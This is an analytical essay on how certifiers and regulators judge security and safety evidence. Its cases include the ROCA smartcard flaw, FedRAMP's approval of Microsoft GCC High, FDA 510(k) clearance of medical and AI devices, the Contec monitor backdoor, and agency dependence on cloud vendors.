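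That program let users export a strong 112-bit key only if they encrypted it under another 112-bit key. An attacker could have the module generate two weak 56-bit keys, find each by trying every possibility, and join them into a 112-bit key. The attacker could then export the bank's other keys under that one and decrypt them all. Finding two 56-bit keys takes at most 2^57 guesses, compared with up to 2^112 for a 112-bit key, and in 2001 it took two days. The attack did not go through the hardware, so the hardware's rating may still have been accurate.

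### The ROCA flaw

The ROCA flaw was in a function that had itself been through certification. RSA encryption gives each user a public key and a private key. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who works out those primes can calculate the private key. The German chipmaker Infineon generated its primes with a shortcut called Fast Prime. These primes had a regular structure, which made their product far easier to factor than it should have been.

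*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) puts the worst-case cost of the attack at $76 of rented computing for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. An attacker needed only the public key. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5 and above. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimates that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. They included 800,000 Estonian identity cards, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

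Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that Germany's federal security office had certified Fast Prime, and that nobody knew of or found a mathematical weakness during certification. It credits the researchers who later found one with "advanced mathematical methods". This is partly fair, since the attack was new, but the researchers did not reverse-engineer the chip or its software. They collected a large number of keys from smartcards and studied their statistical properties, which an evaluation laboratory could also have done.

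More disclosure by Infineon would therefore not necessarily have exposed the flaw, because somebody would still have had to think of looking for it. In a presentation on ROCA, Ansper (2017) said that certification shows only that the vendor implemented certain functions according to specification. Patel similarly says that the evaluation manual, which divides the laboratory's job into prescribed "work units," has "no work unit for finding an unknown flaw."

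### Vulnerabilities across certified products

To see how common such failures are, Janovsky and colleagues built software that matched Common Criteria certificates against the US government's public vulnerability database. Of 5,356 certificates, 362 covered products with at least one recorded vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified and 41% before. The 41% may include flaws that the vendor had already fixed or that lay outside the part of the product the laboratory examined, because the software could not identify such cases.

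Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but about as many of them. The correlation between a product's assurance level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too small to distinguish from chance (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation between level and average severity was −0.28. This is some evidence that closer checking prevents the worst mistakes, though makers who seek high levels may simply be more careful. The study had no matched group of uncertified products, so it cannot measure how much certification helps overall.

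The vulnerability counts also depend on who was able to look for flaws. The database held only two distinct vulnerabilities for certified smartcards, one of them ROCA. The researchers left smartcards out of these comparisons because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database. A product may have a clean public record only because outsiders cannot easily inspect it.

### The argument from missing evidence

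FedRAMP's "lack of confidence" in GCC High seems to lead directly to a refusal, but the reasoning depends on three premises:

1. A certifier should certify a product only if it has adequate evidence that the product meets the requirements.
2. After a fair attempt, the evaluator has not obtained that evidence.
3. The certifier has no adequate evidence from anyone else.

If all three are true, the certifier should not certify the product. This does not mean that the product is insecure or that everyone using it should stop.

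The first premise can hold even though no evidence proves a product secure, as ROCA showed, because adequate evidence can fall well short of proof. A laboratory learns something when it attacks a product competently and finds nothing, but not when it is unable to carry out the attack. If a certifier ignores this difference, buyers get the same certificate in both cases. Instead of refusing a certificate, a certifier could publish a weaker verdict, as Huawei's oversight board did when it offered only "limited assurance" and explained why. This gives buyers more information than a refusal would, provided they read past the headline.

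Microsoft disputed the third premise when it told FedRAMP to accept the earlier reviews by the Justice Department and the assessor. Those reviews would refute the premise only if they contained the evidence FedRAMP was missing, not just a favourable conclusion.

Missing documents can be a warning even though, as some objectors point out, a secure product can have poor documents. Suppose that in the earlier market of 80 sound and 20 unsound products, 90% of the sound products' makers can supply a certain diagram, but only half of the unsound products' makers can. The diagram is then missing for 8 sound products and 10 unsound ones, so 44% of the products without it are sound, compared with 80% of the whole market. If it were missing equally often in both groups, its absence would not be a warning.

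A missing record is therefore more telling when the producer needs it to keep the product secure. Huawei needed a record of where its software used each library, because a company cannot reliably repair copies of a library if it does not know where they are. Its newer base station software still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006, and the oversight board blamed poor management of components. If a producer would draw a diagram only for the evaluator, the presence or absence of that diagram is much weaker evidence about the product's security.

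Microsoft raised a stronger objection about the diagrams, that the requirements may be unclear. If they are, the attempt was not fair and the second premise fails. The certifier should then state what it needs and allow time to produce it, but it has no basis for certifying the product until it has the evidence. Clear requirements also have a drawback. Common Criteria publishes its test procedures for many products in advance, which lets vendors prepare, but evaluators may miss a flaw that no listed test would reveal. A good evaluator needs some freedom to ask unexpected questions, even though vendors will sometimes find those questions unfair.

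Disclosure can also be dangerous, because a detailed description of a system's defences would help an attacker, and source code may be a company's most valuable property. The Banbury centre was an attempt to address both concerns. Its evaluators held high-level security clearances, and Huawei's headquarters had approved the building to hold all of the company's source code. This arrangement was expensive, and the clearance rules left few people to hire. It also concentrated a great deal of sensitive knowledge in one place.

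But secrecy has not always protected users. The ROCA attack required no secret information about the chip, and criminals were tapping payment terminals while the evaluation report remained confidential. A producer may have good reason to keep its designs from the public, but that reason rarely applies to a vetted evaluator on secure premises.

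## Similarity as a substitute for proof: clearance of medical devices

A regulator can avoid much of the work of showing that a new product is safe by checking whether it is similar enough to an older one. The FDA does this for about 98% of the medical devices that need its review before sale, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. This route is called clearance, or 510(k) after a section of the law. The other 2% or so go through premarket approval, which is more demanding. IntuitionLabs, a technology firm, counts 3,238 clearances in fiscal year 2025.

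FedRAMP's reviewers could not get the evidence they asked for. An FDA reviewer may get all the evidence they request and still not know whether a device helps patients, because a comparison with an older device often doesn't require evidence of benefit.

### Devices already on the market in 1976

The federal government had no power to keep a new medical device off the market until Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The Supreme Court described the events that led to the law in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). In 1970 a company began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device it promoted as safe and effective. Many users became pregnant or developed serious infections, and a few died. Pacemakers and heart valves also caused scares.

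The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only meet general rules, such as those on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices must also meet controls specific to their type. Class III includes devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers, and these normally need premarket approval.

Congress could not withdraw all existing Class III devices while the FDA reviewed them, so it let them stay on sale. That alone would have given their makers a monopoly, since any new competitor would have needed approval first. Congress therefore let companies sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. In 1982 the FDA's commissioner described the provision as a way to market "me-too versions of pre-1976 devices".

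The exception soon became the main route. According to figures from 1987, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) submission. A congressional report found that nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced between 1976 and 1983 entered the market as equivalents. Congress tightened the law in 1990, but the practice continued. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, the FDA cleared another 228 Class III submissions between 2003 and 2007. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the FDA should either move such devices to a lower class or require premarket approval for them.

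### How a clearance review works

The maker first chooses a predicate, the older device with which the FDA will compare the new one. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a predicate can be a device sold before May 1976, one the agency has moved out of Class III, or one that itself came through the 510(k) route. The maker must submit its comparison at least 90 days before it plans to start selling, and must wait for clearance.

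Reviewers first check that the two devices have the same intended use. A new group of patients or a new disease makes the use different if the change could affect safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison with the predicate cannot adequately evaluate.

Reviewers then compare the devices' technology, including the materials, design and energy source. A new device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use and technological characteristics as one legally on the market. If the technology differs significantly, the maker must show that the difference does not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness" and that the new device is as safe and effective as the legally marketed one.

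A description of specifications and materials is usually enough for features the two devices share. Differences may require laboratory tests, and sometimes studies in patients. By law, the FDA may request only the minimum information it needs to decide whether the devices are equivalent, and must consider the least burdensome way for the maker to supply it.

If the maker's data are insufficient, the FDA finds the device "not substantially equivalent", though the maker can try again with better data. The FDA therefore refuses clearance when it cannot determine similarity, which is stricter than FedRAMP was with GCC High. But reviewers don't examine whether the device would pass if judged on its own.

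A device with a new use, or one that raises different safety questions, also fails the comparison. It goes into Class III and needs premarket approval unless it qualifies for De Novo review, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A De Novo applicant has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. Once the FDA grants the request, other makers can use that device as a predicate.

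### From device A to device D

In a 510(k) review, the FDA relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate is acceptably safe. That finding may itself rest on a comparison with an older device, and so on back to 1976.

Surgeons implant mesh to support weak tissue. In a hypothetical series of four meshes, surgeons have used mesh A in the abdominal wall since before 1976. Mesh B has a finer weave, mesh C adds a coating to B, and mesh D is a version of C for a different part of the body. Each maker tests its own change in the laboratory, and reviewers reasonably accept each small step. But nobody has compared D with A or tracked how patients fare with D.

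Tests have limited precision, so mesh D can be worse than A even if tests found D no worse than C, C no worse than B, and B no worse than A. Exact comparisons would rule this out. Suppose the tests cannot detect a rise of up to a fifth in the failure rate. If 5% of A meshes fail within ten years, the rate could reach 6% for B, 7.2% for C and 8.6% for D without any test showing a difference. The rate could equally well fall, since engineers usually try to improve their products. The comparisons give little assurance either way, and later meshes can pass them while sharing any flaws that A had.

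*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, calls this build-up of small changes in technology or in the part of the body treated "predicate creep". The paper reports that researchers have named predicate creep as a cause of well-known failures involving metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical mesh.

Real chains of predicates can be long and complicated. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 as far back as public records allowed, and found 771 links among 477 meshes. Some chains could not be traced further because the records did not identify a predicate. A long chain can make it very hard for a surgeon to find out whether anyone ever tested the original in patients, though it does not make a mesh unsafe.

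### Does equivalence mean safety?

Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker, which failed in December 1990. She needed emergency surgery, and her doctor thought the failure was probably due to a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Medtronic had notified the FDA in October 1982 that it planned to sell that model of lead, and the agency cleared it on November 30. When Lohr sued, the company argued that the clearance protected it from her claim of negligent design.

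The Supreme Court disagreed. It endorsed a lower court's description of the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety" and observed that the FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's design for safety or efficacy.

Industry lawyers say critics give this too much weight. *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the case concerned a temporary arrangement, under which a maker only had to show equivalence to a device from 1976. The law firm Butler Snow says clearance now provides the "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" that Congress intended.

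The 510(k) process has changed. A 1990 law wrote the current test into statute, including the requirement that a device with different technology be as safe and effective as its predicate, the marketed device it is compared with. The FDA also says it considers safety in every 510(k) review. But it still describes the test as comparative, and a comparison with a poorly understood predicate cannot establish much about the new device.

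The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, reached a similar conclusion in 2011 after the FDA asked it to examine the programme. Its committee said clearance could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness while the legal test remained substantial equivalence, and it recommended a new system. It did not say cleared devices were generally dangerous, and it saw no public health crisis. The FDA declined to abandon the programme.

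### What recalls can show

Much of the evidence about cleared devices comes from recalls, in which a maker corrects a faulty product or removes it from use. Although a Class I device carries the least risk, a Class I recall is the most serious kind, for faults with a reasonable chance of causing severe injury or death.

Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined 113 recalls of the most serious kind from 2005 to 2009. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that 80 of the devices had come through the 510(k) route and 8 were exempt from review. Excluding the exempt devices, the 510(k) share is 76%, well below Shapiro's figure of 98% for all reviewed devices. The average cleared device was therefore probably less likely to have a serious recall than the average approved one. This doesn't vindicate the 510(k) route, because the riskiest devices are supposed to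 go through approval.

The study's more useful finding is that 13 of the 80 cleared devices were Class III, so they had received a lighter review than the law generally intended for that class. Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that an approval review might have found some of the risks sooner, although the trials in such a review can be too small to reveal them.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), writing in *JAMA*, examined whether devices were more likely to be recalled if their predicates had been. Of 156 cleared devices with Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021, about 28% had a predicate with a Class I recall. In a separate comparison, devices with such predicates were about six times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices without them. Inherited design flaws would explain this, but so might differences in risk between kinds of device, since a device and its predicate tend to be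 of the same kind. Also, if a predicate was recalled for a manufacturing fault, that would be little evidence of a flaw in the design another company copied.

Defenders of the route point out that few cleared devices are recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (2026) supports them, finding that 197 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 (about 6%) were later recalled, and only 11 had a Class I recall. But the most recently cleared devices have had less time to fail. A recall also happens only if somebody notices a fault and acts on it, and a device that is harmless but useless may never be recalled.

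The better argument for clearance is that similarity is evidence of safety. If surgeons have put a mesh in many thousands of patients over twenty years with few complications, a near copy will probably be safe too. That record can be better evidence than a new trial. If a complication affects one patient in 200, there is about a 22% chance that none of the patients in a 300-person trial will have it.

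But the argument assumes that somebody kept track of those patients and that the new device's maker kept whatever made the original safe. A device can serve as a predicate as soon as the FDA has cleared it, because the law does not require a predicate to have a long record.

Demanding full proof for every device would also require far more reviewers. If the 3,238 clearances of 2025 had each taken 1,200 hours, the average for premarket approval in 1987, they would have occupied about 2,200 full-time reviewers for a year. At 20 hours each, they would have occupied 36. Both averages are old, but the gap helps to explain why Congress has kept the comparison despite the criticism. For a simple device much like its predecessors, comparison is probably the sensible choice.

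### Devices that use AI

The comparison is harder to defend for AI software. Two hip implants of the same metal and shape should behave alike in the body, but two programs that look for tumours in scans, with the same intended use and a similar design, can make different mistakes because their developers trained them on different images.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) states its main result in its title. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices. Three is a tiny share, but an outcome study is a demanding test, because a program can read scans accurately without changing what happens to the patient. Weaker evidence is often missing too. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024, 24% of which had no clinical performance study. Of the studies that were done, 8% followed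 patients forward in time and 2% were randomized trials.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, most for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general.

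Some early clustering of recalls was inevitable, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. But Lee and colleagues also made an estimate that allows for this, in which 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and another 1.7% over the two after that. The early concentration therefore seems to be real, as one would expect if some faults appear only when doctors start using a product.

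Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a cohort study, also lists missing information on clinical performance among the factors most strongly associated with recall.

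Neither result proves that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip clinical studies may be less careful in other ways. Publicly traded manufacturers made 53% of the AI devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. Another possibility is that these companies' products have more users, who find more faults.

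Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA require prospective studies or issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would let useful products reach patients early, but it depends on the agency letting a clearance lapse after hospitals have come to rely on the device.

### Security duties since 2023

A good safety record is weaker evidence about security than about most other risks. Unlike a surgical mesh, an encryption method can become weaker when somebody publishes a paper on how to break it. An older monitor may have gone twenty years without a break-in because nobody tried, and a reviewer could then learn almost nothing from its record about the security of a new monitor on a hospital network.

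Congress addressed this in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the device law. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* imposes duties on anyone who seeks clearance or approval for a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this definition to include devices whose only connection is a USB port.

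The maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, release patches, and list the product's software components. These duties took effect on March 29, 2023, and apply to every main route to market, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The FDA said it would generally not turn submissions away over the new requirements alone before October 1 of that year (FDA, 2023). Since then, it has been able to refuse to accept an incomplete submission before review starts.

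FedRAMP spent years asking for diagrams of a service that agencies were already using. The FDA can demand the paperwork for a new device before any hospital has bought it, when refusing clearance disrupts far fewer people.

The FDA's February guidance (FDA, 2026) recommends several diagrams with explanatory text. One shows the whole system and its connections. Others trace the path of a software update from the company's server to the device, or show how the design would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. The agency also recommends a report on penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device, and wants to know how independent the testers were. This guidance does not bind makers, but they still have to satisfy the statute.

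The FDA also describes how poor security can lead to a refusal. Suppose the alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption it needs against a newly discovered threat. The reviewers would ask for more data and, if the answer was inadequate, would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to its predicate. A manufacturer therefore can't justify weak security in a new device by pointing to the same weakness in an old one. For security, the agency has partly replaced comparison with a standard that the device must meet on its own.

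A complete submission can still be inaccurate, and most of the evidence still comes from the maker. The duties also do not apply to a device already on the market unless its maker files a new submission, for example to modify it. The FDA keeps its general authority over the safety of older devices, but it has to go back and review them to use that authority.

### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000, one of those older devices, is a Chinese-made bedside monitor that tracks heart rate, blood oxygen and other vital signs. Resellers sell it under other names. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that the monitor's software had a hidden remote function.

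According to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), the backdoor contacts a fixed internet address and copies any files it finds there over the monitor's own, without checking where they came from. Whoever controlled that address could take over the monitor. Public records linked the address to a university, not to a medical company or hospital.

The monitor also sent patient data to the same address. CISA's researchers built a simulated network, connected a monitor with an invented patient, and saw the monitor begin sending data as soon as it started up. They saw it try to reach the real university address but did not observe any communication with that address. The FDA's safety notice, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), said that the agency knew of no injuries or deaths related to the flaws.

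An outside researcher had reported a vulnerability in the monitor, and CISA found the hidden function while checking Contec's proposed fixes. One fix left the network connection off at startup, but the function switched it on by itself. In July 2025 the FDA announced a patch that removed the monitor's networking altogether. By then it had classified the problem as a Class II recall, the middle level of severity, according to a letter in which Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the FDA and CISA to review Chinese-made devices cleared before the new security duties took effect.

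The security company Claroty calls the problem an insecure design rather than a "backdoor", because Contec's manual gives the same address as the one hospitals should use for their central monitoring system. This weakens CISA's suggestion that a bare numerical address might give somebody deniability, but it does not explain why the monitor would overwrite its own files without checking them or recording the change. That behavior is CISA's main reason for doubting that the function was an ordinary update system. The public evidence does not settle what Contec intended, but a careless design would expose patients to much the same risk as a deliberate backdoor.

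Comparing the monitor's specifications with those of an older one would probably not have revealed this code. Today's rules might not reveal it either if the manufacturer left the function out of the diagrams it drew. Analyzing the finished software or watching where the monitor sends its data would be more likely to expose it. The FDA now recommends software analysis, but leaves the manufacturer to carry it out and report the results.

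Some of the monitors on sale also differed from the device the FDA had reviewed. The agency had authorized the monitors only with wired connections, but it learned that some were available with Wi-Fi or cellular connections.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. This rule suits a hip implant better than an AI program, which its developer may want to retrain several times a year. Congress let the FDA authorize a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device in the same 2022 law that created section 524B. The maker describes the changes it expects, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

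With such a plan, the FDA judges the maker's future testing as well as the present product, so the details of the tests matter. Suppose a program detects 92% of cases of a disease, and its plan allows any update that loses no more than one percentage point. If the maker compares each update with the version before it, the program could fall to 86% after six updates without breaking the plan, whereas it could not fall below 91% if the maker always compared updates with the version the FDA cleared.

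Congress guarded against a similar drift between products. A company that uses a device with a change plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not a version the maker has since updated under the plan.

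## Dependence: products already too widely used to refuse

FedRAMP said it approved GCC High because refusing would disrupt the agencies already using it. A careful and honest certifier can reason this way, and may even be right. But it can then approve a product that it should have refused on the same evidence a few years earlier.

### What dependence is

Users depend on a product when replacing it would take so much money and effort that they keep it despite faults that would have stopped them from choosing it. They would have to move data, rebuild connected software and retrain staff, and they would lose work in the meantime.

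A popular product need not create dependence. Millions of people may use a web browser that each of them could replace in minutes, while a single agency may depend on an obscure payroll system. An agency can also depend on one supplier even when there are other good ones, because it cannot afford to leave the one it built its systems around.

Dependence also differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. A captured regulator would approve a poor product even if nobody had installed it. A certifier constrained only by dependence would refuse the product at that stage but approve it once it was widely used. A single late approval fits either explanation, but FedRAMP's decision to end its first review of GCC High is evidence against capture.

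### The argument for approving a product already in use

FedRAMP's reasoning about GCC High can be written out as an argument with four premises:

1. Agencies already rely on the product for important work.
2. If the certifier refuses it, those agencies will have to leave it.
3. Leaving would harm them more than the product's security risks do.
4. Approval with conditions lets the government watch the product and press for improvements.

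The certifier should therefore approve the product with conditions.

The first premise was true of GCC High. The second is less certain, because each agency decides for itself whether to run a system. The Government Accountability Office's *Cloud Computing* (2026), a study of 24 large agencies, found that some accept the risk of using an unauthorized service when authorized ones are scarce. Defense contractors had less freedom, since Pentagon rules tied their cloud products to FedRAMP's standards.

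The third premise requires an estimate of the security risk, which reviewers cannot give if they cannot reach a verdict. The cost of moving thousands of employees to new software is easy to picture, but without an estimate, people can easily treat the risk as zero. The fourth premise depends on someone enforcing the conditions.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that existing users should keep the product. Approval also encourages adoption by agencies that have never installed it and could avoid it without having to replace anything.

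### How the same evidence gives two answers

Suppose using a product instead of the alternative brings an agency a benefit of 1 and an expected security loss (the possible losses weighted by their probability) of 3. Once the agency has installed the product, switching away from it costs 5.

Before installation, approval would bring the agency a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 3, a net loss of 2, so the certifier should refuse. After installation, refusal would cost the agency the benefit of 1 and a switching cost of 5, but save it the expected loss of 3. The agency would be 3 worse off, so the certifier should approve. With 50 agencies, wrongly approving before installation would cost 100 and wrongly refusing afterward would cost 150, but the right decision in each case stays the same.

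At the start, the certifier should refuse any product with an expected loss above 1. Once agencies have installed the product, the threshold rises to 6 because they now face a switching cost. The reviewers have learned nothing new about the product in the meantime. The agencies face this cost because the rules let them use the product during the review. A product between the two thresholds will pass only if it spreads before the certifier decides.

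Approving the product is not an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on because of money already spent. The installation bill is in the past and should not count, but the switching cost of 5 still lies ahead. Compared with never having installed the product, approval leaves the agency 2 worse off and refusal leaves it 5 worse off. The certifier is choosing the smaller loss, though it could have avoided both by deciding earlier.

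The best decision in this example would be to let current users stay but bar new ones. FedRAMP's cover report on GCC High, which warned agencies of unknown risks, was a small step in that direction, but it left new agencies free to buy the product.

### What it costs an agency to leave

Some switching costs come from licence terms. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) found that five of six randomly chosen agencies, including the Justice Department, had encountered restrictive software licences. Vendors required three agencies to pay again for licences they already owned before using the software in the cloud. Two agencies faced extra fees for running a vendor's software on another company's cloud. One agency had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its data when the contract ended.

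Six agencies are too few to represent the whole government, and the officials could not say how much the restrictions had cost. They also told GAO that they had not seen many such cases and did not consider them a significant problem.

Agencies can become locked in to a vendor even without restrictive licence terms. Officials at some of the agencies said they had configured their software for a particular cloud provider and that changing provider would be "cost prohibitive". The Office of Personnel Management was the only agency that reported no restrictive licences, but it was consolidating its cloud services with a single vendor, and GAO warned that this could lock it in too.

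Cloud companies often let customers move data in for free but generally charge them to take it out, according to GAO's 2026 study, which can add to the cost of leaving. Using several vendors from the start would reduce dependence, but 11 of the 24 agencies reported difficulty doing so. Labor Department officials said that some code could move between clouds, but the underlying technology, security and cost models generally could not.

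The Defense Department objected that GAO treated lock-in as bad. It said that relying on one provider's special features is often the right choice if an agency understands its dependencies and has a documented exit plan for critical work. The worked example partly supports this. If an exit plan cut the switching cost from 5 to below 2, the certifier would be right to refuse the product even after agencies had installed it.

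### Spreading first and disclosing later

A producer who foresees this has a reason to get the product installed first and supply the evidence later. If the product's expected loss is 3, the certifier will refuse it if the evidence comes early and approve it if the evidence comes late. The certifier might try to prevent this by announcing that it will refuse any unproven product, however many agencies use it. But the producer may not believe the threat, because it can work out that a refusal would leave each of those agencies 3 worse off. The certifier has a commitment problem, because it would do better if it could bind itself in advance but will later have good reason to back down.

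Refusing one product at a loss of 3 might persuade other producers that the threat of refusal is real. Each similar product that this deters saves every agency 2, so deterring two would more than offset the loss. But the benefit is hard to see because it consists of bad purchases that agencies never make.

Microsoft's sales of security software show how a company can plan to benefit from switching costs. In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks, the White House asked technology companies for help. Microsoft offered agencies its premium security tools free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them. The tools came with its G5 licence, which cost nearly 60% more than the G3 licence that many federal employees used. An earlier free trial of a single security tool had attracted few users. Former salespeople told ProPublica that the consultants were crucial to the new offer because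 they would make the upgrades "sticky".

Sales staff expected few agencies to undo the installation when the free period ended. "It was explicit that this was the end game," one former sales leader said. The Defense Department, which had resisted the upgrade for years because of its price, began paying for it, as did many civilian agencies. Microsoft says its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent government request for better security, and that agencies were free to choose other vendors. Both accounts could be largely true, since the upgrade could both protect agencies and lock them in.

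Microsoft benefited from the delay in its GCC High documents, whatever the reason for the missing diagrams, but none of this shows that it delayed them on purpose. A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Microsoft's representative had complained that the delay was hampering the company's ability "to get this out into the market full sail".

AI companies have recently offered agencies introductory prices of $1 for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 47 cents for Google's Gemini and 42 cents for xAI's Grok, among others. ProPublica compares these offers to Microsoft's free upgrades and warns that costs could rise sharply later. In September 2026 GSA announced a 50% discount on usage-based prices for ChatGPT, with no minimum order. An agency on those terms can stop using ChatGPT without breaking a spending commitment, but it would still have to rebuild any work designed around it.

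### Who gets the blame, and when

A refusal causes disruption at once, and everyone affected knows who caused it. The harm from a bad approval may come years later or never. If hackers break in, the breach may go undetected, or the flaw they used may have nothing to do with what the reviewers missed. The official who signed may have left the job by then. The White House called Brian Conrad about the 2023 breach of GCC, but he had not been running FedRAMP when it authorized that product.

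Suppose a refusal is certain to bring complaints, while an approval carries a 10% chance of a breach during the official's time in office. If investigators would trace half of such breaches to the approval, the official has a 5% chance of being blamed for approving. That blame would have to be more than 20 times as great as the blame for a refusal before the official would be better off refusing. An official could respond to these incentives without being dishonest, by paying more attention to an agency's complaints than to a possible attack.

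A breach can shift the balance. Conrad now expected to be blamed for the next one, and he ended the GCC High review within months of that call. By late 2024 the GCC breach was more than a year old, and agencies and contractors had been pressing for a decision. This pattern fits the blame explanation, but it is a single case, and the director and the review team had also changed.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings on Microsoft

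The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, investigated the 2023 breach. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that Microsoft's email service admits users who present a token, a digital pass that the company signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open organizations' accounts as well. The hackers entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

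Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large cloud outage, before it had finished moving them to an automatic system. Customers notice an outage immediately, but an old key does no harm until somebody steals it, so the decision to stop resembles a certifier's reluctance to refuse a product in use.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, using logs available only with the more expensive G5 licence. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, then left that explanation uncorrected for months after realizing it had no evidence. When the review ended, the company still did not know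 how the hackers had obtained the key. The board acknowledged that Microsoft had cooperated fully.

One of the panel's seven grounds for criticizing Microsoft was that its products are "ubiquitous and critical", which the panel said required the company to meet the highest standards. Nine months later, FedRAMP treated the wide use of GCC High as a reason to approve it despite the unanswered questions.

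The breach also suggests that an agency's expected loss may rise as others join, though the worked example held it constant. The stolen key could open almost any account on Exchange Online, and a service with more customers is a more valuable target. If wider use pushed each agency's expected loss above 6, refusal would again be the right choice, even after installation.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older authorizations, including those for services that have become especially widely used. It also wanted government experts to hold special reviews in high-impact cases, and the results to inform decisions about whether to continue an authorization. None of its 25 recommendations was for agencies to buy less from Microsoft.

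### What the government bought next

Within weeks of the findings, the news site Axios published a draft Pentagon memorandum that would have required parts of the Defense Department already using Microsoft 365 to upgrade to the most expensive licence. The stated reasons included the security tools in that licence. Senators Schmitt and Wyden (2024) wrote to the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, who had sat on the panel that criticized Microsoft. They accused the department of "doubling down on a failed strategy" and asked whether it had considered that an adversary might need to breach only one company. An agency worried about the security of a product it cannot leave may end up buying more from the same company.

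Federal reliance on Microsoft continued. In September 2025 the company agreed to government-wide discounts, and its *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) says existing G5 users would get Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to 12 months. In June 2026, *Dell Secures $1.4B USAF Contract for Microsoft 365 Renewal* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the Air Force had renewed its Microsoft licences through April 2029.

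A severe official finding about Microsoft's security evidently did not stop the government from buying its products. These purchases do not prove that officials felt trapped, because they may have liked the prices or believed that Microsoft had fixed its problems.

### When approval is still the better choice

Defenders of approval can argue that refusal would leave the product in use without oversight. This is a good reason to approve if agencies would keep the product and the certifier has no power over products it has not approved. But it is in tension with the claim that refusal would force agencies to stop using the product. An agency that keeps it has no switching costs, and one that drops it does not need the oversight. Some agencies might keep it and others drop it, so a certifier relying on both claims should find out roughly how many would do each.

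Approval is also right if the alternative is worse. The expected loss of 3 in the example is the loss beyond what the agency would suffer without the product. Suppose instead that 3 is the product's total expected loss, and that an old data centre has an expected loss of 4. Moving to the product would then be worth 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, and the certifier should approve it even before anyone installed it. Justice Department officials thought the cloud was an improvement on their old data centres. The case for GCC High is weaker if the realistic alternative was another company's cloud, although GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies had trouble obtaining authorized services at all.

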